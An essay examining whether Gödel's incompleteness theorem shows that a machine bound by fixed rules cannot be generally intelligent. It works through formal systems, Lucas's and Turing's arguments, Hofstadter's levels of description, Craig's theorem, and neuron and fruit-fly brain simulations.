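# Whether a generally intelligent machine must reason within a fixed formal system

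## Formal systems, programs and the argument against thinking machines

Artificial general intelligence means a machine that is competent, as people are, across an open range of tasks. People have long disputed whether such a machine can exist, partly on logical grounds. Every computer follows fixed rules, since its circuits obey physical laws and its program determines each step. Some philosophers and mathematicians have concluded that a computer's reasoning must therefore stay inside one "formal system", a precise language with fixed axioms and fixed rules of proof. In 1931 the Austrian logician Kurt Gödel proved that any such system, if it is consistent and can express elementary arithmetic, leaves some truths unproved. Proponents of the argument add that people can recognise truths that such a system cannot prove, and conclude that no computer can match people.

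*Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) defends the claim that general intelligence in machines is impossible against the objections that brains are physical systems and therefore computable, and that language models keep scoring higher on benchmarks. Gödel's theorem is only one route to this conclusion, but the argument from it comes closest to a proof, so a reader who knows a little logic can check it line by line.

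### A formal system worked in full

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Gödel’s Incompleteness Theorems* defines a formal system as a set of axioms together with rules of inference for deriving new theorems from them. A mechanical procedure must also be able to tell whether a given statement is an axiom and whether a given step follows a rule, so it can check any proof without understanding it.

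The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented a tiny example, the pq-system, for his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*. Its only symbols are `p`, `q` and the hyphen. MIT OpenCourseWare notes on the book give the whole system in two lines:

- **Axioms.** Every string of the form `xp-qx-` is an axiom, where `x` stands for a row of hyphens.
- **Rule.** If `xpyqz` is a theorem, where `x`, `y` and `z` stand for rows of hyphens, then `xpy-qz-` is a theorem too.

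Here is a proof in the system:

1. `--p-q---` (an axiom, with two hyphens for `x`)
2. `--p--q----` (the rule, applied to line 1)
3. `--p---q-----` (the rule, applied to line 2)

If we read `p` as "plus", `q` as "equals" and a row of hyphens as a number, line 3 becomes 2 + 3 = 5. Every axiom is a true sum, and the rule adds one to both sides, so every theorem is true. A system that never proves anything false is called *sound*. So the string `--p--q---` (2 + 2 = 3) has no proof. Checking a proof only compares shapes and does not use this reading.

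The formal systems used in mathematics have richer languages but the same structure. Gödel began *On Formally Undecidable Propositions of Principia Mathematica and Related Systems* by noting that mathematicians had already formalized large parts of their subject, so that proofs followed "a few mechanical rules".

### Programs, and why they match formal systems

A program is a finite text of instructions that a machine carries out step by step. Some programs halt, while others run forever, such as one that searches the whole numbers for a number that is both even and odd.

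Programs are texts, so we can number them all. Avigad (2005), in *Incompleteness via the halting problem*, uses the fact that a single program can simulate every other program. Given the number *i* and an input *x*, it does whatever program *i* would do with *x*. A computer that can run such a program is universal, as an ordinary laptop is if we ignore the limit on its memory. An argument about "machines" can therefore usually be an argument about programs, since different hardware changes a program's speed but not what it can eventually compute.

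A formal system can be turned into a program, and a program into a formal system. For the first direction, *Undecidable problems in quantum field theory* (2022) describes two programs. The first checks whether a text file contains a valid proof of a given statement. The second runs the first on every possible text file in turn and halts if it finds a proof. This program is easy to adapt so that it never halts and instead prints the last line of every valid proof it finds. The adapted program eventually prints every theorem of the system and nothing else. The theorems therefore form a *listable set* (also called "recursively enumerable"), which is a set whose members some program can print one after another.

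Listing a system's theorems is weaker than deciding whether a given string is a theorem. Every theorem eventually appears on the list, but waiting for a string that never appears may not reveal that it is a non-theorem. In the pq-system, counting hyphens settles every case, but no program can do so for a consistent system rich enough for arithmetic.

Any program that prints sentences corresponds to a formal system. Its starting state is the axiom, its instructions are the rules of inference, and the sentences it prints are the theorems. A record of its run is a proof, in the minimal sense that each line follows from the one before by a rule and a second program can check it. This correspondence shows little about the program, since even a program that prints only false sums corresponds to a formal system, though an unsound one.

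### A truth that the machine never prints

In plain terms, Gödel's first incompleteness theorem is that there will always be true mathematical statements that do not follow from a given system's axioms (Wolchover, 2026, *What Do Gödel's Incompleteness Theorems Truly Mean?*). The proof depends on a sentence that refers to itself. Raymond Smullyan's puzzle about a printing machine, retold on the blog The Universe of Discourse, shows how a sentence can do this. In the machine's code, `NPR*` followed by some string means "this machine never prints that string written twice", so `NPR*FOO` means that the machine never prints `FOOFOO`. In the same way, `NPR*NPR*` means that the machine never prints `NPR*NPR*`. If the machine prints this string, it has printed a falsehood, and if it doesn't, the string is a truth it never prints.

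The same idea works for programs. Let M be any program that prints sentences, including sentences about which programs halt, and suppose that M is sound: whatever it prints is true. Now build a program G, which closely follows a construction by Ron Maimon in Maimon and Matos (2014), in *Versions of Gödel’s incompleteness Theorem*:

1. G reconstructs its own text and uses it to form the sentence "G never halts".
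2. G runs M and compares each sentence that M prints with this one.
3. If the two ever match, G halts. Otherwise G keeps running, even if M stops.

Step 1 is less circular than it looks. Programmers write self-copying programs, called quines, as an exercise. These usually use a version of Smullyan's doubling, in which the program contains a template and writes it out twice, once as instructions and once as quoted data.

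What does G do when somebody starts it?

- Suppose G halts. Only one thing can make G halt, namely M printing "G never halts". But then M has printed a falsehood, and M is sound. So G never halts.
- Suppose M prints "G never halts", perhaps after a billion years. G is running M, so G would come to that sentence and halt. We have just seen that G never halts. So M never prints the sentence.
- M never prints "G halts" either, because that is false.

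"G never halts" is therefore true, but M never settles it. If M lists the theorems of a formal system, "G never halts" is a Gödel sentence for that system, a true sentence that the system cannot prove. Avigad compares it with Gödel's original sentence, which amounts to "I am not provable", whereas this one amounts to "the search for a proof of me never ends".

The derivation holds however M works internally, whether it applies rules to axioms or runs a neural network, but it relies on M being sound. A program that prints every possible sentence will eventually print "G never halts", along with many false sentences.

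Logicians can replace the assumption of soundness with a weaker one, consistency. A system is *consistent* if it never proves both a statement and its negation, but it may still prove falsehoods. Oberhoff (2019), in *Incompleteness Ex Machina*, gives the example of a leader who falsely denies that a reactor is on fire but doesn't contradict himself as long as he sticks to his denial. Similarly, a consistent system might prove the false sentence "G halts". For any particular number of steps, it could also prove that G is still running at that point, and no single one of these proofs would contradict the claim that G halts eventually.

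In 1936 the logician J. Barkley Rosser found a way around this. In Oberhoff's program version, a program B searches the system's proofs for one that settles whether B halts, then does the opposite. It halts if it first finds a proof that B never halts, and loops forever if it first finds a proof that B halts. Either way, the search is finite, so the system can also prove what B actually does, which contradicts the first proof and makes the system inconsistent. A consistent system able to reason about programs therefore cannot prove either that B halts or that it never halts.

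The second incompleteness theorem is that no consistent formal system with enough arithmetic can prove the standard sentence expressing its own consistency. This follows from the result about G. Such a system can prove "if this system is consistent, G never halts", so a proof of its own consistency would give it a proof of "G never halts", which it cannot have. *The Busy Beaver Competition* (2009), a survey of the small programs that run longest before halting, gives the example of a machine that lists a theory's theorems and stops if it meets a contradiction. If the theory is consistent, the machine runs forever and the theory cannot prove that it does. *Provability of Consistency* (2026) accepts that the standard sentence is unprovable but argues that it demands more than consistency requires, and that ordinary arithmetic can verify its own consistency in another sense. That would weaken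 arguments that rely on a machine's inability to prove its own consistency, but it would not affect the result about G.

In *Limitations on Accurate, Trusted, Human-level Reasoning*, Panigrahy and Sharan (2025) adapted G to AI systems. Their system A receives a program and answers "well-behaved" (it always halts), "not well-behaved" or "don't know". In the simplest case, A always answers and gives the same answer to the same program every time. Their program runs A on the program's own text, loops forever if the answer is "well-behaved", and stops otherwise. If A never makes a false claim, the program must stop, and A can never give the correct verdict. A person who assumes that A is accurate can prove in a few lines that the program stops. Panigrahy and Sharan conclude that no system can be accurate, trusted and human-level at once.

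This is a theorem, but "human-level" in it means that the system can solve every instance for which a human has a provably correct solution, so a single miss is enough to fail. The comparison is also uneven, because the program uses A's output and never the person's. Panigrahy and Sharan say they are not trying to separate human reasoning from every possible AI system.

### The argument

With these pieces in place, the argument against thinking machines takes four lines:

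1. A machine runs by fixed rules.
2. Whatever runs by fixed rules reasons inside one formal system.
3. A general intelligence does not stay inside one formal system.
4. So no machine is generally intelligent.

The conclusion follows if the premises are true. The match between programs and formal systems is the main support for premise 2. G is supposed to support premise 3, because if a person can see, for every M, that "G never halts" is true, then no single M lists everything the person can conclude.

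An early version of the argument appears at the end of *Gödel's Proof*, the 1958 book by Ernest Nagel and James Newman. They observed that the calculating machines of their day followed a fixed set of built-in directives, which they likened to the fixed rules of inference of a formal system. Gödel had shown that innumerable problems in elementary number theory lie beyond any fixed axiomatic method. They concluded that such machines could never answer these problems, however ingenious or fast they were, whereas human mathematicians could always devise new principles of proof.

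Their conclusion was milder than line 4. They saw "no immediate prospect" of robots replacing the human mind, but allowed that the brain may have built-in limits and denied that Gödel's theorem rules out a physical and chemical explanation of reason. They also wrote that the brain seems to embody "a structure of rules of operation" far more powerful than that of any machine then conceived. This is hard to reconcile with premise 2. If the brain also runs by rules, then either it too reasons within one formal system, or running by rules doesn't confine a reasoner to one.

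The Oxford philosopher J. R. Lucas made premise 2 explicit and argued for it in *Minds, Machines and Goedel* (Lucas 1961). He held that a machine is essentially "a concrete instantiation of a formal system". Lucas argues that a machine has finitely many parts, so it has only a definite number of types of operation and of initial assumptions. Each initial assumption can be written as an axiom and each type of operation as a rule of inference. Any run of the machine then becomes a sequence of formulas, each obtained from earlier ones by a rule. This sequence is a formal proof, and the machine's conclusions are theorems of the system. The machine need not be deterministic, since Lucas lets it choose at random between permitted operations.

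Lucas is right that a machine's operations can be written down as a sequence of formulas produced by fixed rules. Like the earlier step from programs to systems, this shows that a program could list all the machine's possible outputs. But Lucas also needs the formulas to be the machine's conclusions, and the operations to be inferences from one to the next. Both hold by design for the machine he describes, which he supposes somebody has built to produce theorems of arithmetic and which may make only valid moves. For a machine that multiplies large tables of numbers and prints a sentence at the end, most lines of the written record would be of the form "memory cell 12 now holds a 1". Those lines follow strict rules, but they aren't claims about arithmetic that the machine has reasoned its way to. "Runs by fixed rules" can describe a machine's parts, its program, its beliefs or its concepts,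 and premise 2 is more plausible for some of these than for others.

*A Non-Formulable Theorem* (2026) applies an argument like Lucas's to large language models, which are programs trained on text to continue text. It treats such a model as a finite syntactic system and seeks a self-referential sentence that the model cannot derive. The theorem requires the system to be coherent, but the paper grants that no single fixed way of reading a language model makes it coherent on all inputs. Although the model's possible outputs are still a listable set, the derivation of G assumes an M that prints only truths, so it does not apply to a model that contradicts itself from one prompt to the next.

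## Four ways a reasoner can be bound by rules

Premise 2, that whatever runs by fixed rules reasons inside one formal system, doesn't specify which rules it means. A "reasoner" here is any person or machine that accepts statements, and a machine "accepts" a statement if it prints it as an answer. Fixed rules can bind a reasoner in four ways:

- It is *bound in its parts* if each of its smallest working parts, such as a logic gate or a neuron, obeys fixed laws.
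- It is *bound in its program* if one unchanging program fixes its response to every input, given the inputs that came before.
- It is *bound in its beliefs* if it accepts a statement only by deriving it, through other statements that it accepts, from fixed axioms by fixed rules of inference.
- It is *bound in its concepts* if its original design already fixes the full range of things it can represent.

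The definition for beliefs is strict because a looser one would cover everybody. Matos (2014), in *What are the recursion theoretic properties of a set of axioms?*, points out that any theory has a trivial set of axioms, in which every theorem counts as an axiom. In the same way, we could call each of a person's beliefs an axiom and declare the person bound. So under the definition, whether a reasoner is bound depends on how it came to accept the statement.

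### Five test cases

Two of the cases in this table, the clerk and the machine that types "0 = 1", come from Alan Turing's *Computing Machinery and Intelligence* (1950).

| | Parts | Program | Beliefs | Concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pocket calculator | yes | yes | roughly | yes |
| Proof assistant | yes | yes | yes | disputable |
| Weather simulation | yes | yes | no | yes |
| Clerk with a rulebook | yes, if physics covers brains | only at the desk | no | not by the book |
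| Machine that types "0 = 1" | yes | yes | trivially | yes |

The calculator comes close to Lucas's picture of a machine. It works out 47 + 38 by fixed rules for adding and carrying, and a schoolchild could write out similar steps as a derivation. But many simple calculators give 0.9999999 for 1 ÷ 3 × 3, and no sound system of arithmetic would prove that those are equal.

A proof assistant such as Lean is software that checks each step of a proof written in a formal language. It accepts a theorem only when given a complete derivation from its axioms, so it is bound in its beliefs by design. Its language is also fixed, but users keep defining new notions in it, and people can reasonably disagree about whether these are new concepts or only combinations of old ones.

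A weather simulation divides the atmosphere into boxes and uses a fixed program to repeatedly update the temperature, pressure and humidity in each. Monday's run may forecast rain for Friday, and Tuesday's run, using new measurements, may forecast a dry day. If both forecasts were theorems of one system, that system would be inconsistent, and in standard logic an inconsistent system proves every statement in its language. Yet the simulation does not produce every possible forecast. We could restore consistency by reading each forecast as a statement of what the program computes from that day's measurements, but such a statement is about the program, not Friday's weather.

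Turing used the clerk to explain what a digital computer is. In his day a "computer" was a person who calculated by hand, and he imagined one working from a book of rules with "no authority to deviate from them in any detail". The employer changes the book for each new job. The rules determine only what the clerk writes, so a clerk required to write "0 = 1" on every line could do so all day without believing it.

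Turing's other machine types "0 = 1" over and over. Everything it types is a theorem of a system with "0 = 1" as its only axiom and no rules of inference. So the machine is bound in its beliefs, though it does hardly any reasoning for rules to bind.

### Errors of functioning and errors of conclusion

Turing introduced this machine to answer the claim that machines cannot make mistakes, which he thought confused two kinds of mistake. A machine makes an error of functioning when a mechanical or electrical fault causes it to depart from its design, and an error of conclusion when it types a false statement. Philosophers usually discuss abstract machines, which are mathematical idealisations and by definition cannot make errors of functioning. But such a machine can still make errors of conclusion, as the "0 = 1" machine does on every line while working perfectly.

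Errors of conclusion arise only when somebody attaches a meaning to the output. In the pq-system, the theorem `--p-q---` means 2 + 1 = 3 if we read `p` as "plus". If we read `p` as "times", it means 2 × 1 = 3, which is false even though the proof still follows every rule.

Turing gives the example of a machine that draws conclusions by scientific induction, generalising from the cases it has met. This method will sometimes produce false conclusions. Elsewhere in the paper he remarks that most English children decide that everybody speaks English and that learning French is silly. A program that reached the same conclusions from the same evidence would have made no error of functioning.

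A machine with a burnt-out transistor departs from its program but remains bound in its parts, because the transistor still obeys the laws of physics. A machine can also reach a false conclusion without breaking any rule. Being a machine therefore does not guarantee the soundness assumed in deriving G.

### Rules of conduct and laws of behaviour

Some people argue in the opposite direction, from the absence of rules in human life to the conclusion that people are not machines. Turing called this the argument from informality of behaviour. He agreed that nobody can write rules of conduct for every eventuality. A rule to stop at a red light and go at a green one gives no answer when a fault lights both. Stopping may seem safest, but that decision could cause some further difficulty later. The argument continues:

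1. If people lived by a complete set of rules of conduct, they would be machines.
2. No such set of rules exists.
3. So people are not machines.

This argument is invalid. It makes the same mistake as "if it has rained, the street is wet; it has not rained; so the street is dry", since somebody may have hosed the street. Turing called the mistake an "undistributed middle", but that name belongs to arguments such as "all students carry backpacks, my grandfather carries a backpack, so he is a student". Zentralwerkstatt's *A Syllogism in Turing's 1950 Paper* fits Turing's case to this pattern by supplying the premises that all men have rules and that machines have rules, with the conclusion that all men are machines. That would be an undistributed middle, but its conclusion is the opposite of the one Turing was criticising. The argument Turing criticised would need the premise that every machine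 lives by a complete set of rules of conduct.

Turing then considered whether rewording could repair the argument. Rules of conduct are precepts that a person can be conscious of and act on, such as "stop if you see red lights". Laws of behaviour are laws of nature applied to a human body, such as "if you pinch him he will squeak". Every machine obeys laws of behaviour, so if we replace rules of conduct with laws of behaviour, the missing premise is true and the argument becomes valid. But then we have no good reason to believe line 2. We can find such laws only by scientific observation, and no amount of observation would entitle us to say, "We have searched enough. There are no such laws."

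Turing supported this with a small program he had written for the Manchester computer, using only 1,000 units of storage. Given a sixteen-figure number, the program replied with another within two seconds. He defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict the answer to a number they had not tried. A short, fixed program can therefore seem to follow no rules to an observer who sees only its answers.

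The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* attributes the confusion to mixing up what people ought to do with what they will do. If the world is deterministic, there are rules for what both people and machines will do. Otherwise, there are no such rules for either, since engineers can connect a machine to a source of chance events. The entry finds no reason to treat people and machines differently regarding what they ought to do, except the question-begging assumption that norms cannot apply to machines.

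The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus (1972), in *What Computers Can't Do*, was less satisfied with Turing's reply. He asked why the burden should fall on those who deny that complete laws of behaviour exist, and he found the phrase "laws of behaviour" ambiguous. It could mean physical laws, which govern how a body moves, or information-processing rules, which would govern how a person gets from what they perceive to what they say and do. Planets obey differential equations without solving them. A cyclist keeps their balance by following curves whose curvature is inversely proportional to the square of the speed, but we have no reason to think that the cyclist uses this rule, even unconsciously. Dreyfus accepted that a digital computer could in principle solve the physical equations for a nervous system, but it would then be processing information about chemistry, not the information that the person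 was processing. So the fact that the body obeys physical laws does not support the claim that thinking runs by rules.

Dreyfus aimed this at optimists about AI, but it also counts against premise 2. If the laws that govern a person's neurons are not automatically rules of the person's thinking, then the laws that govern a machine's transistors are not automatically rules of the machine's reasoning. A defender of premise 2 can reply that a computer also has a program, which a brain may lack, and that the program supplies the rules of reasoning. The premise then depends on whether a reasoner that is bound in its program is therefore bound in its beliefs.

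### Which kinds of binding entail which

A system that is bound in its parts is also bound in a program if the laws its parts obey are computable and deterministic. A program that tracked every part could then, in principle, compute the system's response to any input. If the laws involve chance, the program could compute only the probability of each response. Turing allowed for this with his "digital computer with a random element", whose instructions can include throwing a die.

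A program obtained in this way may look nothing like rules for thinking, since its variables would stand for things like voltages. The fixed rules are also at the lowest level. In a passage in Rutgers' *Lecture 6 Quotes*, Hofstadter says that people change their mental "software rules" as they think, while their neurons keep running in the same way. Turing likewise held that a learning machine obeys fixed rules of operation and that learning changes only more modest ones.

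A program only needs its hardware to be reliable enough. Turing noted that, strictly speaking, no machine jumps from one definite state to another, because everything moves continuously. Treating a light switch as either on or off is a convenient fiction, and programs rely on the same fiction about their hardware.

A reasoner can be bound in its beliefs without being bound in its program. Rules of inference determine which steps are allowed, but they usually allow many at once. A mathematician could accept only what follows from the standard axioms of arithmetic, and those axioms would still not determine which theorem she tries to prove next. Turing observed that the choice among allowed steps makes the difference between "a brilliant and a footling reasoner", but does not affect whether the reasoning is sound.

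A fixed set of concepts doesn't determine a reasoner's beliefs either. A forecaster whose only concepts are "rain" and "dry" could still choose between them by tossing a coin. It is harder to settle whether a fixed program limits a machine to a fixed set of concepts, because that depends on what counts as a new concept.

Premise 2 depends on the step from program to beliefs, which fails for two reasons. First, a fixed program can take in new information. Suppose a program reads reports of the language each passer-by speaks and, after a thousand English speakers, prints "everybody speaks English". We could call its method a rule of inference, since formal systems may have invalid rules, but the reports come from the street and are not axioms fixed in advance.

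The other reason is the gap in Lucas's argument. The steps between a program's input and its answer need not be statements that the program accepts. Few if any of the numbers that lead the weather simulation to "rain on Friday" are claims that could serve as reasons for the forecast. So a fixed program can produce a reasoner's beliefs without making them a formal system that the reasoner reasons with.

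### What a fixed program does guarantee

A weaker claim holds for a program that receives no input after it starts. The statements it ever prints form a listable set, because running the program lists them. This argument doesn't extend to programs that take input. If a program repeats whatever people type, its code is fixed, but what it prints depends on those people. We could instead list everything it would print in response to every possible input, but that list would contain every sentence along with its negation.

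A listable set of statements is not yet a formal system, because a list alone provides no test for whether a given statement is an axiom. In 1953 the American logician William Craig showed how to get around this for any listable set that is *closed under logic*, meaning that it contains every logical consequence of its members. The method is short:

1. Run the program and number its statements in the order in which it prints them.
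2. Keep the first statement as it is, write the second twice, joined by "and", write the third three times, and so on. The results are the axioms.
3. To test whether a candidate is an axiom, count its repetitions. If it repeats one statement seven times, run the program until it has printed seven statements and compare the seventh with the repeated one.

"A and A" follows from A, and A follows from "A and A", so the new axioms have exactly the same consequences as the original list. The test always finishes, because the number of repetitions sets how long we run the program. As Matos notes, this procedure can recognise the new axioms even when no procedure can decide whether a statement is on the original list. In Shoenfield's version, in *Degrees of formal systems*, a theory has a set of axioms that a procedure can recognise if and only if the theory is listable. According to logic notes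 from MIT OpenCourseWare, logicians would therefore gain nothing by allowing proofs to start from axioms that are merely listable.

Craig's axioms are very unlike Euclid's. Ketland, in *Craig's Theorem*, calls the resulting theory "bizarre" and parasitic on the original, and quotes the philosopher Hartry Field's complaint that it doesn't explain its subject through a small number of basic principles. We can write down the thousandth axiom only after the program has printed its thousandth statement, so the axioms give the program no reason to accept its statements.

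Real reasoners also fail to accept every consequence of what they accept. Turing thought that philosophers and mathematicians were especially prone to assume that a mind presented with a fact immediately sees all its consequences. If a program's statements don't include all their logical consequences, we can add the missing ones. The larger set is still listable, so Craig's method supplies axioms for it, but it will contain statements that the program never prints. If the program has ever contradicted itself, the larger set contains every statement in the language. The formal system still exists in that case, but it gives no information about which statements the program will print.

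The reasoner also need not know anything about this system. Proudfoot's *A New Interpretation of the Turing Test* quotes a 1948 report in which Turing wrote that one man might consider an object intelligent while another did not, because the second had "found out the rules of its behaviour". Such rules describe the object from outside. It behaves the same way whether or not anybody has found them, and it may be unable to find them itself.

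Premise 2 is therefore true of an isolated program if it means only that some formal system, possibly inconsistent and unknown to the reasoner, contains everything the program prints. Premise 3 must then mean that no such system contains everything a general intelligence concludes. But every person makes finitely many statements in a lifetime, and every finite set is listable, so in this weak sense every actual person also reasons within a formal system. A defender of premise 3 must appeal to what a person could conclude with unlimited time, which nobody can observe.

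## Brains as systems of rule-governed parts

If running by fixed rules confined a machine to one formal system, it would confine people too, because a human brain also consists of parts that obey fixed laws. This reply is the *parity argument*:

1. The working parts of a human brain, such as its neurons, obey fixed laws.
2. People are generally intelligent.
3. So fixed laws in the parts do not rule out general intelligence.

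A single example refutes a claim of impossibility, so the conclusion follows if the premises are true. A neuron grows, ages and changes its connections, but the physics and chemistry governing these changes stay the same. Few would deny that people are generally intelligent, though anyone who defined general intelligence as success at every possible task would have to.

The argument shows that a computer can be generally intelligent only with the further premise that some program could follow the neurons' laws closely enough to reproduce what a person can do. The argument with this premise added is a form of *mechanism*, the thesis that some computer program could fully reproduce the human mind.

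An Indiana University page on Hofstadter's books describes a bolder version, in which consciousness may emerge from "a formal system of firing neurons" and computers will therefore attain human intelligence. That doesn't follow, because a suitable program might exist mathematically but be too large or intricate for anyone to write. Rapaport (2022), in *Will AI Succeed?*, claims more modestly that there is no known logical or mathematical reason to think that AI won't succeed. He thinks that only a logical or mathematical argument could prove some part of cognition uncomputable, because computability is a mathematical notion. No such argument is generally accepted in the way that the proof about halting programs is. Physicists could still find evidence of an uncomputable process in the brain, which would undermine the inference from brains to computers but would not be a proof.

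### Fixed rules below, shifting thoughts above

Hofstadter spent much of *Gödel, Escher, Bach* on how rigid rules could give rise to flexible thought. His answer was that the rules and the thoughts belong to different *levels of description*, which are vocabularies for describing the same system, each with its own regularities. The rules governing neurons stay fixed, while habits of thought, described at a higher level, can change.

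Ants provide a simple example. Suppose two paths lead from a nest to the same food, one 10 centimetres long and the other 20. Each ant walks a centimetre a second, leaves scent, and prefers whichever path smells stronger. The first ants choose at random. An ant on the short path makes a round trip in 20 seconds and an ant on the long path takes 40, so after two minutes the first has laid scent on six round trips and the second on three. Later ants therefore favour the short path and add to its scent, until nearly all the traffic goes that way. Biologists have watched Argentine ants settle on the shorter of two paths like this. No ant compares the paths or has a rule about length. If the food runs out, the scent evaporates and the colony can settle on a different route, though each ant still follows the same rule.

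Hofstadter took the idea much further in a comic dialogue. An anteater describes his friend Aunt Hillary, an ant colony who is a good conversationalist. He draws trails on the ground, the ants rearrange themselves in response, and he reads the new arrangement as her reply. The ants understand none of this. Several levels lie between the ants and the conversation: ants form teams, teams carry signals, and larger patterns of activity, which Hofstadter calls symbols, stand for things in the world. Her ants once made up a different colony, a mathematician named Fermant, until a thunderstorm washed it apart. The survivors regrouped as Aunt Hillary, so the same ants following the same rules produced two characters with nothing in common. Hofstadter doesn't explain how trails of ants could encode a sentence, and the story is an illustration rather than evidence.

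Hofstadter (1982), in *Artificial Intelligence*, a technical report subtitled "Subcognition as Computation", used this picture to criticise the AI research of the time, much of which tried to write down the rules of thought directly. He argued that the computation happens in *subcognition*, the many small processes below awareness. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon had said that everything of interest in cognition takes longer than a tenth of a second, about the time a person needs to recognise their mother. Hofstadter replied that everything of interest takes less time than that. A *New York Times* piece, quoted in a forum thread titled *The man who would teach machines to think*, summarises his complaint as being that the field was caught up in mimicking logic and deduction.

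The rules of Lucas's machine govern its conclusions directly, whereas in the kind of machine Hofstadter recommended, the fixed rules would govern only small events that are not conclusions.

Hofstadter also used a puzzle by Lewis Carroll to show why the laws governing a reasoner's parts differ from the rules the reasoner follows. Carroll's Tortoise accepts two premises but refuses to draw the obvious conclusion until Achilles adds a premise stating that the conclusion follows from them. The Tortoise then demands another premise to justify using that one, and so on forever. A reasoner who needed a rule for applying every rule could never begin. Hofstadter says people and computers can begin because their hardware runs according to the laws of physics. A person's neurons obey those laws without the person having to accept them as premises.

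In a review of the book, William Davis objected to how Hofstadter likened the brain to a formal system. On Davis's reading, the laws of neurophysiology serve as the formal system's rules, and thoughts "float" on top of them. Davis found this model too restrictive to reconcile mind and brain, and thought the floating remained only a metaphor. He also pressed a dilemma that Hofstadter had raised. If we describe thought neuron by neuron, we lose sight of what the thoughts are about, and if we describe it as problem-solving, we lose the precision of the lower level. Davis proposed extending the model with an analogy between thinking and speaking, so that we would characterise thoughts, like sentences, by their relations to one another and to their context.

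Davis is right that Hofstadter does not explain the link between neurons and meanings. The parity argument does not need that explanation, because it relies only on the fact that human thought arises in a brain whose parts obey fixed laws. The argument is also stronger without the comparison to a formal system. The firing of a neuron is an event, not an assertion, so it is neither an axiom nor a theorem. Writing the firings down as strings would repeat Lucas's confusion of a machine's operations with its reasoning.

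### If the neurons fix the thoughts

Someone might accept all this about levels and still object that the lower level determines the upper one. Only one route can emerge from a given state of every ant and layout of the ground, and perhaps only one thought can likewise follow from a given state of every neuron and everything that reaches the senses. If so, the thoughts seem as bound as the neurons.

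Suppose Ana believes there is milk in the fridge, and her neurons, the signals from her senses and the laws of physics together completely determine that belief. She opens the fridge, sees no milk, and changes her mind. Ana is bound in her parts, and if the laws are computable she is also bound in her program. But she isn't bound in her beliefs, because she didn't derive either belief from fixed axioms. Her second belief came from light entering her eyes, and the voltages in her neurons that led to it were not statements she accepted. Whether she is bound in her concepts depends on whether an idea she will form at forty counts as part of her design at birth.

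The laws that govern the brain's parts also determine very little by themselves. Identical twins who grow up in Lima and Osaka are subject to the same laws but will probably speak different languages. The laws determine a thought only together with the brain's present state, which a lifetime of experience has shaped, and whatever the senses are taking in.

People are generally intelligent even though their brains are made of parts that follow fixed rules. So even if following fixed rules is a constraint, as an objector might insist, it cannot be what keeps machines from general intelligence.

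### How well programs reproduce neurons

The step from brains to computers requires that a program can simulate what neurons do. In 1952 the physiologists Alan Hodgkin and Andrew Huxley described the electrical impulse in a squid's giant nerve fibre with a small set of differential equations. They calculated from these equations that the impulse would travel at 18.8 metres a second, and they measured 21.2.

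Neurons in the mammalian cortex are harder to predict, but simple models do fairly well. In *Predicting spike timing of neocortical pyramidal neurons by simple threshold models*, Jolivet and colleagues (2006) injected fluctuating currents into 24 neurons from rat cortex. They tried to predict when each neuron would fire, using a model that fires whenever a smoothed version of the input crosses a moving threshold. The model predicted up to 75% of the firing times to within two milliseconds. No model of this kind could predict all the rest, because a real neuron doesn't respond identically when it receives the same current twice.

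An injected current is much simpler than the thousands of inputs that a cortical neuron receives along its branches. In *Single cortical neurons as deep artificial neural networks*, Beniaguev, Segev and London (2021) trained artificial networks to imitate a detailed simulation of one such neuron with all its inputs. They needed a network with five to eight layers to match it millisecond by millisecond. A single neuron is therefore far more complex than a unit in an artificial network, though this does not make it uncomputable. Because the target was a computer simulation, the result doesn't show how closely the network would match a living cell.

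### What simulated fly brains do

The fruit fly is the best test of whether simple neurons and a correct wiring diagram together produce behaviour. In 2024 a consortium of laboratories published the wiring of an adult female's brain, which has 139,255 neurons. In September 2026 researchers at the Howard Hughes Medical Institute's Janelia campus, Google and other partners followed with the wiring of a male's brain and central nervous system (Januszewski and Jain, 2026, *5 amazing visuals show how the male fruit fly's brain map*).

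Most of the simulations described here build on a model by Philip Shiu and colleagues (2024). *Mechanistic bridges from receptors to whole-brain dynamics* (2026), a review, gives its size as 127,400 neurons and more than 50 million synaptic connections, and calls its treatment of the neurons highly simplified. The rules are short enough to state in full, with the values given in *Specific, cumulative and reversible odour learning in a whole-brain connectome model* (2026):

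- **Leak.** Each neuron has a voltage, which drifts back towards its resting value of −52 millivolts. Incoming signals push it up or down.
- **Fire.** If the voltage reaches −45 millivolts, the neuron fires. The voltage returns to −52, and the neuron cannot fire again for 2.2 milliseconds.
- **Pass on.** After a delay of 1.8 milliseconds, each neuron that it connects to receives a push of 0.275 millivolts per synapse. The push excites or inhibits, depending on the chemical that the sender probably releases.

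The push fades in about 5 milliseconds, while the voltage takes about 20 to respond, so a single synapse raises the receiving neuron's voltage by about 0.043 millivolts at its peak. The gap between rest and firing is 7 millivolts, so one neuron needs roughly 160 synapses onto another to make it fire unaided. The strength of the push is the model's only free parameter. Shiu and colleagues set it so that a taste of sugar activates the neuron that extends the fly's proboscis, and the model still worked when they changed it by 30%. *Sensorimotor behavior from an untrained brain-and-nerve-cord connectome* (2026) uses the same values for another female fly's brain and nerve cord, and reports behaviour that emerges without training.

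In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems connected a replica of 139,255 neurons to a simulated body, which walked, turned and groomed its antennae. Nexithon Technologies' *The Fly in the Machine* (2026) puts the simulation's behavioural accuracy at 91%, but notes that the fly cannot form a memory because the model has no rules for changing the strength of its synapses. That is a serious omission in anything offered as an uploaded fly. By November 2026, the odour-learning model, a simulated brain of 139,248 neurons, could learn specific and reversible associations between smells, although its author had to add several components that come from neither the wiring diagram nor Shiu's model.

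Attempts to reproduce movement have also succeeded, but with added parts. *The cyborg fly* (2026) reports that reflexes survive when engineered actuators move the body, while coordination needs stand-ins. 许 (2026) reports in *科学家利用大脑图谱预测虚拟果蝇运动*, for China Science Daily, that a team including Mason McGill at Janelia combined the wiring with machine learning. The team linked each of a digital fly's 96 leg muscles to the motor neurons that contract it, and linked thousands of bristles and other sensors to their neurons. Prompting the fly to walk left or right produced activity like that of living flies in neurons that run from the brain to the nerve cord. Activating those neurons while the fly walked forward made it turn. 许 also points out that a wiring diagram shows how a nervous system is organised, not how it operates.

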